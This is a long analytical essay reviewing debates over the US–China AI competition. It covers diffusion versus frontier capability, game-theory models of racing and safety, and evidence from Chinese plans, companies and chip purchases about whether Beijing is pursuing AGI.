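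In 2026 Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in both countries, used much the same reasoning to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line and that rivals soon copy any lead, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. Once good models are cheap and plentiful, Graylin argues, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them best. He adds two kinds of competition to the arms race and the simple race to be first: an innovation race that many can win, and a platform race in which the most widely adopted ecosystem does best. He says America invests in the arms race and the simple race, while China increasingly competes in innovation and platforms.

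Graylin's most telling example is military. The Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and according to reports he cites, American forces planned operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, a lead of a few months at the frontier had disappeared before the new models reached the planners.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, describes the Chinese approach as three races to make models more efficient, get people using them, and build them into physical things such as robots. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, the published version of his testimony to Congress, shows how much the two countries' spending differs. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In early 2026, the four largest American cloud companies planned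 to spend $650 billion that year. Chan says America would have the decisive advantage if compute and AGI were all that mattered. But he also cites industry constraints, and companies short of chips may concentrate on efficiency because they have to. Their strategy therefore isn't good evidence that the frontier doesn't matter.

Graylin and Ding disagree partly because they measure different things. Graylin points to industrial robots, new power stations and downloads of Chinese models, while Ding looks at software skills and ordinary firms' use of digital tools. Graylin also cites China's share of the world's AI papers and its lead in most of the "critical technologies" that an Australian institute tracks, but these measure innovation rather than diffusion, and Ding tells people to ignore such statistics. Nobody can tell from the 700 million downloads of Alibaba's models what people did with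 them. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, warned in the roundtable that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven up close and easy to overstate.

Kang found a figure in Ding's own book that favours China. Rising efficiency, rather than more workers and machines, accounted for 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. Ding answers that China's GDP is still only about 65% of America's, and that it trails by more in efficiency. Both could be right, because a country can improve quickly and still be far behind. The theory alone is little help in predicting which country will gain more from AI.

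In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre treat innovation as one of at least five races with China. Others include using AI in the economy and in national security organisations, and shaping the technology that the rest of the world uses. Kahl and Mitre think being first to the frontier is not enough, which is less radical and much easier to defend than Ding's claim that it is secondary.

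### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Electricity raised productivity only decades after the dynamo, once owners had reorganised their factories and retrained their workers. AI reaches people through the internet, on devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one source of delay, but think it has made diffusion only "slightly faster", because habits and organisations still change slowly.

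Their own example suggests they may be underestimating how much AI differs from electricity. Hardly anyone chose to use thinking models in the year before OpenAI released GPT-5, which decided for itself when to think. Use then rose dramatically. A software update can change how customers use AI overnight, whereas no electricity company could rearrange its customers' factories that quickly. But updates can't change medical liability law, so the example mainly casts doubt on the part of the delay that comes from people failing to learn a new tool.

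AI might also help install itself. At the end of their review, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and can drive its own spread. Ding does not address this question in his response, although it is central to his theory. He thinks countries succeed by training many engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs. If AI agents can connect a firm's databases, rewrite its old software and train its staff, a country short of engineers can rent agents instead, and the skill advantage that Ding sees in America shrinks. Access to capable agents, and to enough compute to run them, would then matter more.

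Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that an AI engineer still has to wait for a regulator's approval or a manager's decision. That is true, but those delays vary a great deal. A software company can reorganise much faster than a hospital, and a government that cares less about consent could push AI into public services more quickly than a democracy, though it might install systems that don't work.

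A model that does research is even harder to compare with electricity, because dynamos did not design better dynamos. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie largely outside the systems themselves. But in a footnote to their September 2025 guide, they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself, which they judged the field was nowhere close to achieving. AI has since taken on a growing share of the leading labs' research, so that judgement deserves less weight now.

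*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows. One of two economies gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Copying tends to close the gaps, but deployment also produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages deployment. When hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself, the lead grows if the product of those two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and deployment would otherwise close. For example, if each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year, the threshold is 0.04, and two effects of 0.3 each would exceed it, since their product is 0.09. Wide use can therefore create a lasting lead by itself, which is a stronger result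 than Ding's theory requires.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with settings drawn at random from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of that half included self-improvement, meaning AI that directly sped up its own progress. That figure is high partly because about five-eighths of all the simulations included self-improvement. Roughly 78% of the simulations with self-improvement reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of those without it. These percentages are shares of random draws, not probabilities.

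That contrast is more useful than the hundredfold figure, which rests on strong assumptions. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that everyone can deploy it reliably, and he bases the speed of deployment on smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% adoption in four years. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider all this far too quick. Still, the simulations suggest that history is a reasonable guide to AI unless AI can improve itself. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, adds that a change can come slowly and still be unlike anything before it, so even a long delay wouldn't prove that AI will affect power as electricity did.

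Finally, people adopt better tools more readily. A firm may reject a model that gets one invoice in ten wrong but adopt one that gets one in a thousand wrong. This is part of why Anthropic ranks model capability above adoption. Ding's own definition of a general-purpose technology includes room for improvement, so it is hard for him to object. His best reply is that a firm needs access to the better model, but its country doesn't need to have invented it. A Chinese or Brazilian firm can profit from an American model if someone will sell it access, just as American manufacturers could profit from German chemistry.

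That reply works only if the inventor can't keep the technology to itself. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites Ding's historical warning that no great power has monopolised a general-purpose technology. Britain tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating, but they left anyway with their knowledge. A closed frontier model is easier to guard than an engineer, because its owner can refuse a customer at any time. Masoud argues that the advantage goes to whoever integrates AI best if followers can soon copy what the model does, but to whoever controls access if chips remain scarce and copying is hard.

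## The case against treating AI as a race

Anthropic wants America to lead in AI models, while Ding wants it to lead in using them. A third group of writers objects to the *race frame*, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them must win. Some think no nation can win, while others think one might but that trying would be too dangerous.

### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the space race ended with the Moon landing but AI has no equivalent endpoint. Companies and armies keep adding capabilities, and rivals keep copying them. The only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to disable the other side for good, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials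 should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

They think an American lead has some value, like a lead in any other competitive industry, which governments weigh against the harm an unregulated industry can do, as with medicines and cars. They regard self-improving AI as a possible exception, but expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity to limit it.

The argument that AI has no finish line doesn't settle much between Anthropic and critics of the race framing, because Anthropic also says there isn't one. Being behind can still hurt a country even if the contest never ends. The argument matters more against people like Aschenbrenner, who think a short lead could decide everything.

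In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) first grant that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, but argue that racing would still be a mistake. They later question that assumption. They suggest that AI at "level 30" might let a country dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a very large lead, and a rival government that saw the gap growing could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres behind it.

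### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The first state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up less safe even if neither meant to attack.

AI is prone to this because the same chips and models can serve a hospital or an army. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that AI capabilities are also hard to measure, so two governments could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning.

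Washington says its export controls protect American security, but Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks Beijing may see them as an existential threat. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In May 2024 it also announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. The fund is weaker evidence of a reaction to the controls, because it was the third in a decade and Beijing had begun investing years before Washington restricted advanced chips. Such steps give American officials new reasons for controls.

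Rendall and his co-authors see three dangers in a race: losing it, starting a war and, potentially far worse, losing control of a superintelligence. A government might start a war if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, as states have done before. A race would also encourage armed forces to automate decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis. And much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the US and China could easily end up fighting anyway.

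Arbel and Tokson are fairly cautious about how likely a preventive war is, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. They doubt that AI would neutralise China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to any network, but they still warn of a pre-emptive strike, because a government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable may be quick to fire them.

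*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, asks why China would do nothing while America built superintelligence. China would probably notice the project, because spies can watch the power stations, buildings, chips and researchers it needs. It might not interfere if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would have to be dangerously close, with nearly all AI resources going into superintelligence.

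### Less time for safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make AI less safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before its successor arrives. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer won't stop when the results are bad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend, would directly remove only one of them. The other four are misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that together overwhelm society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Supporters of racing argue that slower AI would mean slower safety research, because researchers need advanced models both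 to study and to help with the work. That is a good point about alignment, but governments would have to deal with the other four risks partly through laws and treaties, which take time to negotiate however good the models are.

At least one senior official has openly accepted more alignment risk in exchange for speed. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said while ordering AI into military systems that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

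It is less clear how much of the haste comes from rivalry with China. A passage in Amadori and colleagues' survey says the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. If so, a government that stopped talking about China would remove an excuse for cutting corners, but the companies would still want to beat each other. Arbel and Tokson accept that normal competition would continue, but they think developers would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid being sued.

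### A model of the trade between safety and speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this trade into a small mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. It makes these assumptions:

1. There are *n* teams, and each has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
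3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. At *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

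Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win but takes a bigger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

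The table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas for *μ* = 2. At that value, the range of skill is twice the most a team can gain by giving up safety altogether.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
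| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes things worse, and in these cases so do more teams. The outcome also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. As *μ*, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, approaches zero, the teams take no precautions at all.

Surprisingly, knowing more can make a race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

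The model is a way to think about incentives and isn't evidence of how real developers behave. Its teams can't sign agreements, steal from each other or attack each other, and the model ends when one of them builds the first AI.

### When restraint pays

Everyone in that model is already racing. Whether a government should race at all depends on what it expects the other government to do. Suppose two governments, A and B, can each race or hold back. The illustrative numbers below are A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

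| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | *w* | 2 |

Each government values mutual restraint at 4, mutual racing at 2, and restraint alone at 0, the worst outcome. The value of racing alone, *w*, is unspecified. If government A thinks government B will choose restraint with probability *p*, A can expect 4*p* from restraint and *wp* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing.

Restraint is worth 4*p*. If *w* is 3, racing is worth *p* + 2, so restraint is at least as good once *p* reaches two thirds. If *w* is 5, racing is worth 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so A would race even if it were certain that B would not. The threshold is *w* = 4, where winning alone is worth as much as mutual restraint.

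Game theorists call the version with *w* = 5 a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. The version with *w* = 3 is a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case by moving from the first game to the second. They start with 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing, 4 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Then they make three changes:

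1. They cut mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the dangers to safety and peace.
2. They cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage.
3. They raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would bring benefits of its own.

With the paper's final numbers, restraint is the better choice if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other side will also show restraint. The paper warns readers to trust how the numbers rank, not their size.

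The first change, which reflects most of the paper's arguments about danger, doesn't affect what either side should do. Racing together is still better than being left behind, so both sides still race. The danger would change this by itself only if mutual racing were worse than losing. The paper raises this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction may be worse than domination by a rival. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on the second and third changes, and the third counts benefits that the two governments would get only if they managed to cooperate.

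So the dispute depends largely on how much winning alone is worth. Aschenbrenner, who expects the winner to dominate the world, would presumably value it well above mutual restraint. Arbel and Tokson would value it less than restraint, because they expect any lead to be brief. Neither side can do much to settle the dispute by arguing that races are dangerous or that rivals are untrustworthy. The RAND study *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared catastrophic risks to a similar game and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

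### How belief in a race can start one

When *w*, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, is 3, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3.2 to Beijing and racing 2.8. If a year of speeches about winning lowers that estimate to 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Beijing starts to race even though the technology hasn't changed.

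Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Werner describes another way this could happen. American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Chinese leaders can read them too. If those leaders come to believe that the country in second place will face permanent subjugation, they will place more value on winning. In the example, *w* goes up while *p* goes down.

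Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The fiction is that China is racing to build superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doesn't deny that the two countries compete, but he fears that the story will push them into the race it describes.

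Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, gives an example. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. The theory predicts this effect, but the evidence is one person's remark, and nobody has shown that American speeches changed a decision in Beijing. Chinese leaders may pay more attention to chip controls than to rhetoric.

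The argument also holds only as long as the race hasn't begun. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it hadn't, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in October 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence, although others read the evidence about Chinese aims differently. They also noted that Washington was letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country in a race would be unlikely to do. But if Beijing does become convinced that AI is a race, softer language from Washington won't be enough to change its mind.

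### Verification, and a rivalry by any name

One objection is that restraint is worthless unless each side can check on the other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a supporter of racing who says that a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce and that there is "no pause button".

In the payoff example, a treaty's inspections raise *p*, the chance that the other side is holding back, and its penalties for cheating lower *w*. If *w* is 5, inspections alone are useless, because each government would race even if it were sure the other was holding back. A penalty worth 2 would lower *w* to 3, and inspectors would then have to make each side at least two-thirds confident that the other was holding back.

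Frontier models still require huge data centres that are hard to hide, which would help inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this may not last, since better algorithms will let developers do more with fewer chips. Inspections could also expose secrets, and few people have proposed penalties strong enough to deter a country that expected to gain world domination. They therefore make a stronger case that a treaty would be valuable than that the two governments would sign one.

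Some useful steps don't need a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues think countries could likewise share methods for controlling AI, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another approach that doesn't depend on Beijing's agreement. Washington would prepare for whatever happens by making its AI systems more resilient and finding ways to counter new AI weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

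Anthropic objects to this case, arguing that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. Both governments describe themselves as competing, and Chinese hackers and generals would go on using AI if Americans stopped saying "race". Critics of the race frame mostly agree that the rivalry exists. Arbel and Tokson expect "an ongoing competition", and Werner thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage. They object to the conclusion that speed must come before everything else, so one can reject the race frame and still want to guard American models against theft.

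### Whether a large lead makes caution easier

Anthropic's other reply is that a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time for caution. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. *Racing to the Precipice* offers a way to test this.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level at least Δ lower, so its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting its rival to overtake it by being less safe.

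If full precautions would delay a project by 18 months and enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader three months ahead can manage only a sixth of full safety. With a 12-month lead it can manage two thirds, and with a 24-month lead, all of it. On this point, the model's results support Anthropic's position.

But the formula divides the lead by enmity, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. If enmity were 0.5, a lead of nine months would be enough for full safety. Export controls that doubled the lead from six months to 12 while raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would leave safety unchanged. The security dilemma suggests that export controls might well raise enmity.

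The relevant lead is also the one over the second-best team, which may be another American company. If one American developer is three months ahead of another, and the enmity between them is 0.5, the leader can maintain only a third of full safety, even if every Chinese lab is two years behind. The American government could fix this by requiring all American companies to take the same precautions, though it can't require this of Chinese ones. A long lead over China would give it time to act. But it might not, because officials who believe in the race often oppose such rules for fear of losing it. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

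Finally, the model assumes that the loser accepts defeat and that the danger ends with the first AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China not attacking while America pulls ahead. Even if China doesn't attack, a Chinese lab could build its own superintelligence two years later with fewer precautions. America's precautions with the first system would protect people from the second only if American developers had shared what they learned or their own AI could contain the damage.

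## Whether China is pursuing the same goal

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Americans largely made up the story of China racing to superintelligence, and China's published plans offer considerable support for this view. Since 2017 Beijing has written at length about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and very little about AGI. But several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI, and the head of Alibaba talks about superintelligence. It is much harder to tell whether Beijing would back them if it had enough chips, because most of the evidence fits either answer.

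### Targets for using AI

The State Council's 2017 plan set interim and economic targets alongside its headline goal for 2030. According to OECD's *NATIONAL NEW GENERATION AI PLAN*, China would catch up with its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. The planners also wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth 10 trillion by 2030, so they expected most of the money to come from the related industries. China could meet all of these targets without anyone building a machine as capable as a person.

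The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is more specific. The State Council (2025) instructed ministries and provinces to raise the adoption rate of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, turns this into a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which would be far more ambitious. The State Council's examples of smart devices include AI-powered phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables. China could get a long way towards 90% as people replace their old phones, even if many firms kept working much as before. The government has added AI devices to this year's consumer subsidies, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*.

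Besides gadgets, AI Plus also covers science, the first of its six fields, where the State Council hopes AI will speed up major discoveries. The State Council also wants breakthroughs in AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such clusters could train a frontier model or serve an ordinary one to millions of people. In the passage on models, the State Council asks for new architectures and more efficient training but doesn't mention AGI.

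### Twelve characters about AGI

In March 2026 the National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also thinks it has more in common with Trump's Action Plan than people assume. Both plans describe AI as crucial to strategic competition, and the Chinese one uses military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions".

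China's five-year plan mentions AGI in only part of one sentence. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, the planners add 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore development paths for general AI". One English translation says "actively exploring", but the Chinese sentence, as quoted by a commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has no word for "actively".

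Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Another commenter in the same forum thread objects that Chinese AI plans have used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* since 2017. Both could be right, because the phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI but can also mean AI that is merely general-purpose, such as a chatbot. The same ambiguity affects earlier evidence. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a written debate about whether China is racing to AGI, concedes that the top leaders had never used the term before and that this "should make us think", but doubts that they meant anything like superintelligence.

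Trivium reads "explore" as a hedge. It thinks Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up today's models is the only route to general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. That reading fits a less noticed goal in the plan, listed under brain research among the frontier science projects, to build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a different route. Most of the plan's AI policy isn't new. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, many phrases come almost word for word from AI Plus, and the brevity of the AGI reference suggests that Beijing still cares more about near-term uses.

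Competition still matters in the plan. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the plan's military section gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, meaning AI, autonomous systems and networked information. Yin Hejun, the science minister, has called AI the new focus of competition between great powers. Chinese officials can consider AI very important to national power without believing that the best model decides it.

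### What Chinese companies want

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, went much further than any government document in 2025. In a speech quoted in *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)*, Wu called AGI a near-certainty and "a brand-new starting point", after which AI would surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, said in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) that the goal was notable but that "in reality, they're selling cloud services". Wu has a commercial reason to forecast more powerful AI, because it would increase demand for Alibaba's data centres. American companies have the same incentive, and few people conclude from it that they aren't trying to build AGI.

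DeepSeek has less to gain from such talk, since it gives its models away and began as a side project of a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its goal is AGI, and told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has also described AGI as his company's aim.

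By late 2026 some Chinese companies were talking about AI that improves itself. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

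Chinese AI companies are trying to reach the same goal with far less money. Based on figures in Chan's testimony to Congress, published by Brookings, Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, while the four big American cloud companies planned to spend an average of about nine times that much each in 2026. The comparison is rough because not all of the American money is for AI. But Alibaba is one of China's biggest spenders, and Chinese start-ups have much less.

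The start-ups have responded by making better use of the chips they have. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both redesigned attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, which takes a great deal of computation when the text is long. Moonshot's version can handle up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. Chinese labs are also working on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. They seem to be trying to stay near the frontier on a small budget, since they would hardly need any of this work if they wanted only a cheap, adequate chatbot.

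### Choice or necessity

Chan told Congress in Brookings testimony that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" but to improve many industries and services with AI. This is the plainest statement of the view that Beijing chose practical use. China has domestic reasons to want that. VandeHei points out that its population has shrunk for four years running and that it has nearly as many people over 60 as the US has people in total, which helps explain the interest in robots. Youth unemployment is 19%, which might make the government wary of AI that can do any graduate's job.

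The timing also lends this view limited support. Chinese planners were already writing about AI in industry and public services in 2017, five years before Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips, so a chip shortage can't be the original reason for their interest in applications. But ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017, so the planners weren't choosing applications over a race to build better models like it.

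The rival view is that Beijing would pursue frontier models if it could. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao*. Yang Jianlei, one of three scholars who contributed to its *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger"), begins much as Jeffrey Ding does. Yang writes that AI is a general-purpose technology and a tool of production, and that people should stop treating it as a digital life form. Yang sees China's advantages as its electricity, its complete range of industries and its millions of factories where AI can be tried out.

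Yang also describes China's weaknesses. It still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips. It is good at improving other people's inventions, but the main breakthroughs from deep learning to large models came from the West, which leaves China in the awkward position of always catching up. Yang wants it to go "from following to leading". To deal with the chip shortage, Yang proposes giving up the Western "aesthetics of violence", a Chinese expression for brute force, here meaning piling up chips and electricity. Foreign pressure and huge domestic demand will supposedly push China onto a path that suits it better.

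Yang seems to be making the best of a chip shortage, since one of the article's main reasons for avoiding brute force would disappear if China had plenty of chips. But this is one scholar's essay, not policy, and Yang plainly thinks applications are valuable in themselves.

China's current approach probably reflects both choice and necessity, as Chan accepts, but that doesn't settle what China would do if it had enough chips. Anthropic's argument depends only on the prediction that China will pursue the frontier once its leaders see what frontier models can do, so evidence that China isn't pursuing it today doesn't refute the argument.

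### Where the money and chips go

A government that wanted AGI above all would presumably pay for it. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate says Beijing put only $300 million into its much-publicised AI "megaproject" and spread the money across dozens of small research projects instead of one giant cluster. Alibaba plans to spend that much in less than a week. Beijing has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, but Chan identifies AI in robots as a key target and doesn't mention frontier models.

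Chan compares Beijing's effort to build its own semiconductor industry to the Manhattan Project. Beijing's greater focus on chips than on AI labs is weak evidence about whether it is pursuing AGI. It could be seeking self-reliance rather than AGI, since China also needs chips for cars, phones and missiles, but a government that wanted AGI and saw chips as the bottleneck would spend its money the same way.

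How China distributes its scarce chips reveals more about its goal. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including Meituan, a food-delivery firm that trained one entirely on Chinese chips. A state in a hurry to reach AGI would more likely move chips from most of these companies to the best two or three. Yang praises the Chinese system for its ability to concentrate resources and avoid duplication, but Beijing apparently hasn't used that ability with the frontier labs. It is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in DigiChina's forum that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres so that existing chips don't sit idle.

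When Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, Beijing hesitated. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs authorities had told agents the chips weren't permitted, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The hesitation is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is a year or two away and that whoever gets it first wins everything, because a government that believed this would have bought every chip on offer. It makes sense if Beijing expects a longer contest, in which buying too many American chips now would deprive Huawei of customers. The approval suggests that Beijing didn't want its leading companies to fall too far behind in the meantime.

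*The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. This is slight evidence against Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, since they took the free movement of researchers as a sign that the race hadn't begun. But a government would worry about leaks, defections and arrests in any industry it considered strategic.

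Open-weight models are limited evidence that China is pursuing a different goal. A country hoping to dominate the world with a secret superintelligence wouldn't let its companies publish their best work, and the State Council actively encourages them to. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares this to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside": free models attract developers and poorer countries first, and dominance follows. That goal is ambitious, but it depends on adoption. But labs that are behind give up little by publishing, because their rivals already have something better. Chorzempa also notes that nothing in the new five-year plan would stop a lab such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed. If Chinese labs took the lead and still published everything, that would be much stronger evidence.

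Together, this is decent evidence that Beijing was not running a crash programme for AGI, but rather weak evidence about what it would do with more chips. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that it would let Alibaba, DeepSeek and others train much larger models while it continued to promote robots and AI phones.

### What published sources can't show

Reading more Chinese documents probably won't settle whether China is pursuing the same goal. Five-year plans are written to direct the work of thousands of officials, so they don't record what Xi Jinping thinks about superintelligence, and a secret military project wouldn't appear in them. Officials also know that foreigners will translate what they write, which gives them a reason to sound peaceful whatever they intend.

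There is also no single Chinese view. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Xi doesn't dictate all policy, that scholars and scientists help shape it, and that Beijing doesn't fully control companies. Outsiders read essays such as Yang's for clues because they have little other evidence. But an essay in a Party journal might be a signal from the leadership, an attempt to persuade the leadership, or one professor's opinion.

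A government short of chips would promote efficiency and applications whether or not it wanted to build AGI, so China's promotion of them is weak evidence of its goal. Its behaviour would depend on that goal mainly if it had chips to spare, which hasn't happened yet. Its leaders may not have decided what they would do then.

### A change of tone in late 2026

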